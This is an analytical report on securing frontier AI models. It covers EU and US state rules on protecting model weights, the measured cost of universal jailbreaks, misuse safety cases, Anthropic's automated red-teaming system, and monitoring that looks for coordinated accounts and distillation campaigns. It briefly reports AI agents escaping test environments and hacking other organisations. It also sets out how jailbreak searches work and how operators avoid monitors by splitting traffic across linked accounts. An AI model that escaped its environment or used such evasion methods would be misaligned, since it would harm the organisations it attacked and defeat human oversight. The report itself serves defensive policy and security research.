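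The code defines insider threats much more broadly than Anthropic did in its ASL-3 standard, which excluded the employees with the most access. The code covers hostile operations by people or AI systems "with access to sensitive organisational resources", and its examples include senior managers and senior researchers. It also counts accidental leaks and models that copy themselves out of the company as insider threats. Anthropic has signed the code, so its Security Goal should cover people its public policy left out.

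Under this definition, the dispute about whether a cloud provider's staff are insiders would also have mattered much less. The goal has to cover both insiders and non-state outsiders, and the staff would be one or the other.

### What a company must do to meet its goal

Measure 6.2 requires defences that meet the Security Goal, including those listed in an appendix. For example, a company must keep a register of every place that holds unreleased weights, encrypt the weights, and review who can use them at least every six months. It must also run background checks on people who might gain access. It may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and phase measures in as a model becomes more capable.

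The appendix lists the same measures whichever attackers a company names. A company that wants to stop a foreign intelligence service has to work out for itself what more it needs. Some of the more demanding measures are also conditional. The appendix requires confidential computing, which RAND places at SL4, only "as appropriate". It requires regular outside security reviews, which RAND makes mandatory at SL2, only if the company's own expertise is inadequate.

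These security duties don't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This is reasonable, because a thief could download the better model instead. It also means the duties stop applying to a company's older models as open models improve.

A company that misses its Security Goal has broken Measure 6.2, but doesn't automatically have to stop work on the model. Under Measure 4.2, it may develop, sell or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. If it finds them unacceptable, it must improve its defences and reassess the risks before proceeding, and restrict or withdraw the model if necessary. The company writes the criteria for this judgement, so it could miss the goal and still find the risks acceptable.

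If someone steals a model's weights in a serious security breach, the company has five days from learning that its model was involved to tell the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models.

### Who has signed, and what the Commission can inspect

The code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign. Companies that don't sign must still obey the AI Act, but they can show that they comply in other ways, so the code doesn't oblige them to set a Security Goal. According to Bertuzzi, companies that sign can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

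A signatory must normally give the AI Office a report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report must include the signatory's Security Goal, all its security measures, and an explanation of how the measures meet the goal and how far they match guidance such as RAND's 2024 study. The signatory may redact only what national security law requires. The public gets at most a summary, so outsiders may never learn which attackers a signatory named.

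The timing of the report leaves a gap, because a company may use a model internally for months before selling it, and a state could steal the weights during that time.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Enforcement starts in 2027 for models that were already on the market when the duties began (SCL, 2025, *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*).

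The Commission first used these powers after AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments in summer 2026 and hacked other organisations. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies volunteered documents, but that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies and had not opened formal proceedings.

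Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption puts these incidents outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, the Commission may also struggle to question how a company protects the weights of a model it is still testing. Staffing also limits the Commission, since the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission's new whistleblower channel could help, because employees know which defences their company actually has in place.

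### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

This wording covers every possible thief, since all are either internal or external, but it doesn't require the developer to name any of them. A developer could comply by describing its passwords, encryption and access logs without saying whether these would stop a crime syndicate or a state.

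New York's RAISE Act will use the same wording when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The current text comes from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The RAISE Act applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

| | EU code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
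| Must the developer name attackers? | Yes | No | No |
| Whom the security must address | Non-state outsiders, insiders and other expected attackers | "Internal or external parties" | "Internal or external parties" |
| What the developer must explain | How its measures meet the Security Goal | How it "approaches" weight security | "In detail", how it "handles" weight security |
| Who sees the explanation | The AI Office; the public gets at most a summary | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions |

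New York's original act came closer to specifying a strong attacker. The version the New York State Senate passed in 2025 required developers to describe protections against unauthorised access, "including by sophisticated actors". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments that removed this phrase were meant to align the act with California's law, and the governor signed them on 27 March 2026.

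New York could still ask developers to name the attackers they defend against without passing another law. The act creates an office within the state's financial regulator that can write rules and consider further reporting requirements. However, Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a draft Senate bill would override state AI laws, so federal law might displace any such rule.

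The RAISE Act is also weak on reporting theft. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but the theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury, a condition the EU code does not have. A spy who quietly copied the weights would probably not trigger the RAISE Act's duty.

Both states may even discourage developers from naming attackers. Developers must follow their own frameworks and must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they do, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that promises to withstand nation-state attackers therefore takes on a legal risk that it could avoid by just listing its access controls. In New York, the penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The EU's maximum is much higher, at €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion.

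### Two hypothetical filings under the EU code

Suppose two developers have equally advanced models and equally good defences, at about RAND's SL3. One names only non-state outsiders in its Security Goal, while the other also names insiders and state intelligence services. The table also shows what happens if the first developer adds insiders.

| Attackers named | Does the goal cover everyone it must? | Would SL3 defences meet the goal? |
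|---|---|---|
| Non-state outsiders | No, because insiders are missing | Probably |
| Non-state outsiders and insiders | Only if the developer has good reason not to expect states | Probably |
| Non-state outsiders, insiders and state services | Yes | Probably not |

The AI Office could reject the outsiders-only filing just by reading it. Once the developer adds insiders, the dispute is about whether it should also expect attacks from states. A developer whose model is barely better than those anyone can download could plausibly argue that no state would try to steal it. A leading developer would find that much harder to argue, especially if its chief executive publicly warns about authoritarian states getting powerful AI. The AI Office could compare the filing with the developer's own capability tests, its plans for the next six months and the goals that rival companies have set.

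The developer that names state services has a sound Security Goal but probably breaks Measure 6.2, because SL3 is not meant to stop states. The other developer has identical defences and may comply fully once it adds insiders to its goal. Unless the AI Office challenges filings that leave out states, companies benefit under the code from naming weaker attackers. A developer that wants to include states can reduce its legal risk by specifying which state attacks it promises to stop, for example only the broad, untargeted campaigns that some states run.

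The AI Office can fairly easily check whether a company has the measures in the appendix, for example by asking for the register of weights or the results of background checks. Checking whether the defences would stop a state is much harder. The AI Office can read reports from red teams and outside reviewers, but these testers are usually weaker than a state. The powers that Gao describes cover documents and models, and don't seem to include anything like the mock attacks that US regulators stage at nuclear plants.

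### Whether companies or governments should choose the attacker

The case for letting companies choose is that they know their models and systems best. A single standard could be excessive for a modest model and too lax for one that can automate research. It could also be impossible to meet. RAND's SL5 design covers only running finished models, so a law that required SL5 throughout training would currently amount to a ban on training frontier models. Companies might respond to such a law by claiming a level of security they don't have.

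One argument for a public minimum is that a company pays the full cost of its security but suffers only part of the harm if someone steals its weights, so it has a reason to plan for an attacker that is cheap to stop. Companies also know less than intelligence agencies about what states can do, which is one reason governments write the design basis threat for nuclear plants. And if each company describes attackers in its own way, customers and governments can't easily compare the companies' security.

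Companies may treat a public minimum as all they need to do, and regulators may base it on what the industry can afford, as auditors suspected in the nuclear case. But these risks are mostly reasons to set the minimum carefully and revise it often.

Legal requirements should probably depend on the attacker. RAND's experts largely agreed on how to stop crime syndicates and insiders, so the law can reasonably require every leading developer to do so. The EU code already partly does this by requiring signatories to cover insiders and non-state outsiders. The experts agreed much less about how to stop states, so for now it would be more realistic to make each company say whether it expects attacks from states, which of RAND's attacker classes it believes it can stop, and why it has left out any stronger ones. The AI Office could probably start asking signatories for this now, using its existing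 power to demand documents.

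## What it costs to get past misuse safeguards

An attacker who can't steal a model's weights may still be able to open an account and use the model. Misuse safeguards are meant to stop customers from getting help with weapons or cyberattacks. It is easier to measure how much effort it takes to get past these safeguards than to steal weights, because testers can attack the real service thousands of times with the developer's permission. But the results only show how much effort the testers needed, and few testers have the resources of a state.

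### What the safeguards do and who attacks them

In refusal training, the developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Attackers can often get past this training with a jailbreak, so developers add filters, which are separate AI models that read requests and answers and block the harmful ones. Developers can also warn, suspend or ban customers who keep making suspicious requests, and check identities so that a banned customer can't simply open another account.

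In its May 2025 report on ASL-3, Anthropic said it exempted some users from its filters after manually checking that their organisations were legitimate, complied with its policies and kept information secure. Such exemptions are useful for work like safety testing, but they also give a patient attacker a way to avoid the filters without a jailbreak. A state could set up a convincing front company or recruit someone at an approved laboratory.

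The usual testers are contractors, people competing for rewards known as bug bounties, and automated search programs. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a public challenge in early 2025 to break the filters on a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It offered $20,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels with a single universal jailbreak, a method that works on most requests of a forbidden kind. HackerOne counted 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats. Four teams shared $55,000, one of which had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes the company's next bounty, which was limited to invited researchers and asked experienced red-teamers to apply.

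A successful claim on a jailbreak bounty is strong evidence against a safeguard. If a freelancer can break it for $20,000, so can a crime syndicate or a state. An unclaimed bounty is much weaker evidence in the safeguard's favour. It suggests that entrants could not find a jailbreak with the amount of effort they thought worthwhile. An intelligence service would probably not enter, and if it found a jailbreak it would have good reason to keep quiet, because the developer would fix anything it reported.

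Tests that only replay known attacks are weaker still. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) adapted attacks to 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority.

### FAR.AI's price for a universal jailbreak

The research organisation FAR.AI has tried to estimate what it costs, in dollars, to get past these safeguards. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested the flagship models that four developers offered in the summer of 2026, using harmful requests in five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks.

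Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand. Each combination went through up to three rounds of testing in each domain. It had to work on at least half of eight requests to reach the second round, and on at least half of 24 new requests to reach the third. If it worked on at least three-quarters of the 72 requests in the third round, the researchers counted it as universal for that domain.

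| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found |

Skill made a large difference on the two weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. An attacker with that expert's experience would probably spend much less than $58. But the expert found nothing on the other two models.

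Results also differed by domain. The figures below are estimates for an attacker who needs a universal jailbreak in one particular domain.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | Over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | Over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
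| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

Biology was the only domain in which all four models resisted the attacks. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on the previous version of Grok, and none were on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 was no better than its predecessor in the other four domains. A developer that says its model "resists jailbreaks" could be describing only the domain it has worked on most.

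### How the estimate works

The estimates by domain assume an attacker who tries combinations one at a time and watches the budget. Roughly, the cost is

price of one attempt × combinations tried before one works × attempts per combination.

Suppose an attempt costs 10 cents and one combination in 20 is universal. The attacker first tries each combination on eight requests. One in ten does well enough to get another 95 attempts, for a total of 103, the number Timm and colleagues use to confirm that a combination is reliable. The attacker therefore averages 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per combination. Finding a universal jailbreak takes 20 combinations on average, so the attacker makes 350 attempts and pays $35. Without the quick check, the attacker would make all 103 attempts on every combination and pay $206.

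Timm and colleagues also raise the estimate when the successful combinations are similar. A model with ten versions of one weakness is harder to break than a model with ten separate weaknesses, because the attacker has fewer distinct weaknesses to exploit.

The dollar figures depend heavily on these assumptions. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the median across the five domains is $393 with the quick check and about $3,300 without it. But Timm and colleagues found that the ranking of the models stayed the same whichever assumption they changed.

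### Why $14,200 is a lower bound

Where the researchers found no universal jailbreak, they had no success rate from which to calculate a price. They instead assumed the highest success rate consistent with finding none, at 95% confidence, as one can with 300 clean tests. This gives the lowest plausible price, because a higher success rate makes the search cheaper. The true price could be far higher, and there may be no jailbreak to find. The entries of "over $14,200" therefore can't be ranked against each other. For example, Grok 4.5 may be much easier to break in biology than Claude Fable 5.

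The bound applies only to someone who searches the way FAR.AI did. Timm and colleagues left out "dynamic" attacks, which change in response to the target's answers, because running them across so many combinations would have cost too much. They acknowledge that these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. An attacker who used them might find a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than $14,200.

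The low prices also cover only the fees for using the model, and they apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. A beginner would have to build or find something similar, so $58 is closer to the cost of one more jailbreak than to the cost of the first. The formula leaves out identity checks and bans, which could matter much more to someone with one account than to a state that can create hundreds.

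In a sample that people had also labelled, the automated graders missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks and counted about 2% of the failures as successes. The models may therefore have had more universal jailbreaks than the tables show. The researchers didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate, so the $58 cost of a jailbreak isn't an estimate of what it would cost an attacker to get a working weapon.

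### What the minimal standard requires

FAR.AI turned the same test into a minimal standard for safeguards. Under this standard, developers should have reasonable, state-of-the-art defences, so that no known or easily discovered version of the jailbreaks in FAR.AI's collection reliably produces useful help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Developers can meet it with methods that their competitors have already publicly described and deployed.

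Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not meet the standard. Their failure is informative about every kind of attacker, because a state can also find anything that a cheap random search can. Timm and colleagues state that meeting the standard does not guarantee a secure model, and a pass mainly tells us about attackers with little money who rely on ready-made methods.

They also point out that terrorists whom one model refuses can try another. For an attacker who doesn't mind which model they use, the relevant price is the lowest price of jailbreaking any model good enough for the job. Anthropic's strong result in chemistry does little to stop someone who can get the same help from Grok 4.5 after spending $102 on a jailbreak. The result matters more if Claude can do something that the other models can't.

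### From red-team hours to an estimate of harm

Developers still have to turn the money or time needed to get past safeguards into an estimate of risk. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could do this. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In their example, a developer has a model that could meaningfully help people cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The developer wants to show that safeguards keep the expected harm below a chosen threshold.

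Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represent what an attacker would need to ask. Red-team testers then try to get the model to answer them, and the developer grades each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). Each tester's results give a curve of requests answered against hours spent. Testers may attempt the requests in any order, which makes their job easier than a real attacker's.

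The developer measures the effect of bans separately, because testers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their hours. A second red team tries to get past the identity checks to find out how large the penalty should be. Experts then use their judgement to adjust for methods that would be illegal for testers to use. This adjustment would be much larger for a crime syndicate that can buy stolen identities than for a law-abiding contractor.

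The combined curves go into what Clymer and colleagues call an "uplift model", which estimates how much harm the AI adds. The expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts per year and D is the damage from a successful one. The function p(t) is the chance of success after t hours of work, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep going. The integral is the average chance of success, taking into account that some people give up sooner than others.

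The developer calculates R for a world without the model and for a world with the protected model. The difference is the uplift. (The printed formula for the world without the model uses the success curve for the unprotected model, apparently by mistake.)

In the paper's model, safeguards reduce harm by making attackers spend longer. Suppose an attacker using the unprotected AI would reach a 2% chance of success after 100 hours, and getting past the safeguards takes another 60. The attacker now reaches 2% after 160 hours, and fewer people persist that long. In the paper's notation, p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q), where r is the number of requests answered, Q is the number an attacker would make per hour with the unprotected AI, and E(r) is the extra time the safeguards add.

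As an example with invented figures, suppose there are 20 attempts a year and a successful one would kill 1,000 people. The average chance of success is 0.1% without the model, 2% with the unprotected model and 0.2% with the protected one.

| Scenario | Expected deaths per year | Deaths added by the model |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 20 | – |
| Unprotected model | 400 | 380 |
| Protected model | 40 | 20 |

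The developer would release the model only if 20 added deaths a year were below its threshold.

Testing continues after release, when far more people start looking for jailbreaks. If the developer expects the risk to pass the threshold, it has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues checked this deadline with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly made the safeguards useless. With their example figures, the risk took three months to pass the threshold, because each attempt to cause harm takes a lot of work even with the model's help. They warn that a month may be too long for threats that need only a few requests or a few days.

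Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters. Most of its inputs are expert estimates, so a precise answer would be misleading. The model is still useful because developers who use it must write down how many attackers they expect and how long those attackers will persist, and other people can then dispute those numbers.

### One hundred hours for an individual and for a team

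Suppose 1,000 individuals want to misuse a model. The time they're willing to spend getting past its safeguards averages 20 hours and follows an exponential distribution, so most give up early and a few persist for much longer. If the safeguards take h hours to get past, the share still willing is e^(−h/20). A separate team of five, working full-time for a year, has about 10,000 hours.

| Hours needed to get past the safeguards | Individuals still willing, out of 1,000 | Share of the team's time |
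|---|---|---|
| 1 | 951 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 607 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 7 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 10% |

Raising the time needed to get past the safeguards from one hour to 100 hours deters more than 99% of the individuals who would otherwise have continued. The team loses half a week if it can divide the work evenly.

Suppose each individual who gets through has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, while access to the model raises the team's chance by five percentage points. At one hour, the individuals account for 0.095 expected disasters and the team for 0.05. At 100 hours, the individuals account for 0.0007, while the team still accounts for about 0.05. The total risk falls by 65%, and almost all the remaining risk comes from the team. A developer that modelled only individuals would report a fall of 99%.

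Five percentage points may be far too high an estimate for a team that already has its own experts. If the model adds only a tenth of a point to the team's chance of success, the total risk falls by 98%, and leaving out the team makes almost no difference. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it excluded some of the strongest attackers from ASL-3. Whether a developer can ignore strong teams therefore depends mainly on how much the model helps them. The hours needed for a jailbreak don't measure that help. The case for ignoring these teams gets weaker as models learn to do things their experts cannot.

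The calculation also treats the two groups as separate. If the team published its jailbreak, the 100 hours would fall to almost nothing for all 1,000 individuals until the developer noticed and fixed it. Clymer and colleagues do consider leaks, and their hypothetical developer buys jailbreaks on black markets when a novice could afford them. Buying jailbreaks would not help against one that a state keeps to itself.

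### The attackers in the safety case

The safety case by Clymer and colleagues covers only "novice actors", defined as individuals with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000. It counts someone as making an attempt only if they spend more than two weeks on it. It excludes experienced scientists, organised groups and states.

A developer couldn't extend the argument to states just by raising the attacker's assumed budget, because several other parts of the argument depend on the attacker being a novice. For example, the red team must be more competent on average than the attackers it represents, which is feasible for novices but probably not for a top intelligence service.

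The developer in the example updates its safeguards once a day to block newly discovered jailbreaks. Experts judge that a novice wouldn't benefit from more than three answers a day, because acting on them takes time. A daily update is therefore fast enough against a novice, but a large team could divide the work and might use hundreds of answers before the update arrived.

The safety case also assumes that nobody has secretly corrupted the model's training data, on the grounds that anyone able to do so would not want to help novices, and that no outsider is both willing and able to remove the safeguards. But a state might corrupt the data for its own purposes, or avoid the safeguards by stealing the weights.

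None of this is a flaw in the safety case, because it defines its attacker clearly. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary of the work, the UK AI Security Institute says it expects some developers to need to account for other threats. The danger is that a company will quote a low estimate of misuse risk without mentioning that it covers only inexperienced individuals with less than $30,000.

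### Anthropic's attempt to outdo its bug bounty

In a February 2026 goal, preserved in *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it might one day need to stop attackers more sophisticated than its existing methods, including the bounty, could simulate. It planned to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters that would be at least as good as all its bounty participants combined. Anthropic hoped this would put it in a position to stay ahead of even state-sponsored groups with large teams.

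In October, Anthropic announced that it had met the goal. It had built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with bounties that ran between April and September 2026. The system and the human participants tried to get past three generations of filters on the same eight biology questions, which gave 24 question-filter pairs. The system found a more serious jailbreak than the best human submission in 23 pairs and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties lasted weeks to months.

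A Chinese news report, 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), adds details from a technical post Anthropic published in November. The system, called Anvil, runs many copies of Claude at once. In one of the biology bounties, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a highly serious jailbreak for only one of the eight questions, and weaker ones for three others. Before Anvil, a developer could easily have taken those 430 hours as a sign that its filters were strong.

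The comparison is good evidence that Anvil is better than bounty participants at finding serious jailbreaks in these filters. It is less clear how much effort Anvil needs, because 24 to 48 hours is elapsed time and many copies of Claude worked in parallel. Anthropic set the test and judged the result.

Bounty hunters still found types of attack that Anvil missed. When Claude sorted samples of the attacks into 54 types, 30 appeared in both sets, 18 only in the human set and 6 only in Anvil's. The types that only Anvil found scored higher on average than those that only people found, but a defender has to block both. If bounty hunters can find attacks that Anvil missed, a state's experts can probably find others.

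Anvil also did better than outside experts on cyberattack tasks. It got past the safeguards in all 24 combinations of task and model, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours. The experts tried 22 and reported success in 11. Anthropic's review found that nine of those 11 successes involved using a second, less protected model for part of the work, which its rules didn't allow. The rule makes sense for measuring one model's safeguards, but a real attacker could combine models.

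The cyber tests give some idea of how much work the safeguards add. Most tasks took Anvil between 100 and 1,000 messages without safeguards and between 1,000 and 10,000 with them. The largest increase was 28-fold, which could turn an afternoon's work into more than a week's for a person typing by hand. For an automated attacker, the extra messages mostly mean a larger bill and more chances for the developer to notice the attack.

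### What Anvil's results imply about states

No state took part in the comparison, so it can't show that Anthropic is ahead of one. The goal was to beat a group of bounty hunters, which a developer can do while remaining well behind an intelligence service. If anything, the results weaken the claim that the filters would stop a state, because they show that a sufficiently capable attacker could break the filters in a day or two.

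Finding no jailbreak with ready-made attacks proves little. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for biology in Claude Fable 5 in July. Anvil, which adapts its attacks to the target's responses, found serious jailbreaks in Anthropic's biology filters the same year. The tests used different questions and definitions of success, so their results don't contradict each other, but a state would be more likely to attack as Anvil does.

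Anthropic can use what Anvil finds to strengthen its filters, and there is some evidence that this works. 智东西 reports tests of a different filter, meant to stop users from extracting a model's hidden reasoning. Anvil needed about three times as many requests to break improved versions of this filter as early ones. Successful extraction in real traffic also fell, from 18.6% to 8.1% for one model and from 33.8% to zero for another. Anthropic doesn't attribute the whole improvement to Anvil, because it made other changes at the same time. A threefold increase in requests would probably discourage an individual much more than a state.

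A state would need something comparable to Anvil, and getting it may be the main obstacle. Anvil's success depends heavily on how strong the Claude model running it is. When Anthropic left that model's own safeguards on, they blocked up to 97% of the test sessions, mostly at the first request, so an ordinary customer can't easily use Claude to attack Claude. Anvil also has tools for probing the filters' scores, which outsiders may lack. A state with a strong model of its own, or a stolen copy of Claude, would not have to get past the attacking model's safeguards and could put its time into making up for any missing tools.

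## Monitoring accounts for state-backed misuse and covert copying

An attacker who gets past a model's filters still has to send requests, and the developer can search its records of those requests for signs of misuse. This monitoring usually comes too late to stop the first harmful answer, but it gives the developer a chance of noticing the misuse within some period, provided it leaves a recognisable pattern.

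Suppose a monitor has a 5% chance of detecting an operation each day. If the days are independent, the chance of detecting it within t days is 1 − 0.95ᵗ, which is 51% after two weeks and 79% after 30 days. An operator who cuts the daily chance to 0.5% lowers the 30-day chance to 14%. Even 14% may be too high, because a monitor that misses a pattern one day will probably miss it the next.

### How work spread over many accounts escapes notice

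A well-resourced operator can make detection less likely by dividing the work across accounts. In a hypothetical example, a developer counts how often each account makes a certain kind of request. Ordinary accounts' daily counts follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 50. The monitor raises an alert above 300, four standard deviations over the average. With a million ordinary accounts, it raises about 32 false alarms a day.

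An operator now wants to make 100,000 extra requests a day. Each of its accounts also carries as much other traffic as an ordinary account.

| Accounts used | Extra requests per account | Average total per account | Accounts that trigger an alert each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 100,100 | 1 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 200 | 23 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 110 | Fewer than 1 |

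The developer can detect the extra requests much more easily if it knows which accounts belong together. Across n linked accounts, the number of extra requests grows in proportion to n, while the standard deviation of ordinary use grows only with √n. Together, the 10,000 accounts make 100,000 more requests than normal, and the standard deviation of their total is 50 × √10,000 = 5,000. The excess is therefore 20 standard deviations, which any monitor should detect. If the developer can link the accounts only in groups of 100, each group makes 1,000 more requests than normal with a standard deviation of 500, so the excess is only two standard deviations.

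Money therefore helps the operator mainly by making accounts harder to link. It pays for separate identities, payment methods and intermediaries, which a state can keep buying for longer than a small criminal group.

The developer could lower the alert threshold for groups to two standard deviations, which would catch about half of the operator's groups each day. But if it sorted its million ordinary accounts into groups of 100, it would also flag about 230 innocent groups a day, which someone would have to investigate. Filtering out false alarms can also discard true ones. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, discusses such a filter in Anthropic's monitoring of its internal use of AI. The filter cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true alarms. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*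 (October 2026), the evaluation group METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents.

Linking requests also depends on keeping records. According to the blog rud.is (2026), Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, because the requests in a harmful campaign may look innocent one at a time. Some customers use services with zero data retention, which don't store their requests. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a new system that combines zero retention with automated monitoring. The monitoring could catch patterns it is already set up to detect, but investigators who later learn of a new pattern can't search past requests for it.

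### The campaigns to copy Claude

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but a rival can also do it covertly through a public service. The rival then gets a copy that has some of the original model's abilities but doesn't have its safeguards, all without obtaining the original's weights.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude in this way. Together they had generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Many of the requests were unremarkable, such as asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, and became suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts. In DeepSeek's case, the accounts shared payment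 methods and synchronised their requests.

The companies bought access through resellers that run large networks of fake accounts. One such network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed copying requests with those of unrelated customers, as in the invented example above.

In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven Chinese companies of further campaigns. It gave figures for five of them.

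| Company | Exchanges observed | Period in 2026 | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | No figure |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 |

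Alibaba made little effort to make each account inconspicuous. At its peak it sent nearly 3 million requests a day, or roughly 850 per account, and added the same instruction to each one. Moonshot was much harder to spot. In the ten-day period, it sent almost 300,000 requests through its 5,380 accounts, fewer than six per account per day. These were real questions from customers who thought they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi, so no single account would necessarily have stood out by the number or content of its requests. Anthropic still found the campaign, which is good evidence that linking accounts can detect a large operation.

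Finding a campaign doesn't necessarily end it. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. An early count can also be far too low. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft* reported on a letter to US lawmakers that put Alibaba's campaign at 28.8 million exchanges through nearly 25,000 accounts. The letter was public by late June, when Ofonagoro (2026) covered it in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. The September figure, which runs to July, is more than five times as high.

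The remaining two companies show how a copier can avoid opening suspicious accounts. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect the reseller's customers' conversations. Monitoring might catch the reseller, but a company that only buys transcripts has no account to monitor.

Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence, using evidence such as network addresses and details attached to requests. Outsiders can't check most of this. China's government has rejected similar claims made in a US intelligence advisory that named six Chinese firms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

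### What state-linked operators achieved before and after a ban

The September report also covers suspected state operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It links one to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. Its operators targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They used AI at every stage, including to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Anthropic eventually cut off their access but couldn't recover what they had taken.

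A ban can also come after the attacker has stopped needing the model. The Next Web reports that a subscriber used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic believes the subscriber is a consultant working with Mali's state intelligence service. The finished system ran on local models, so banning the account had no effect on it.

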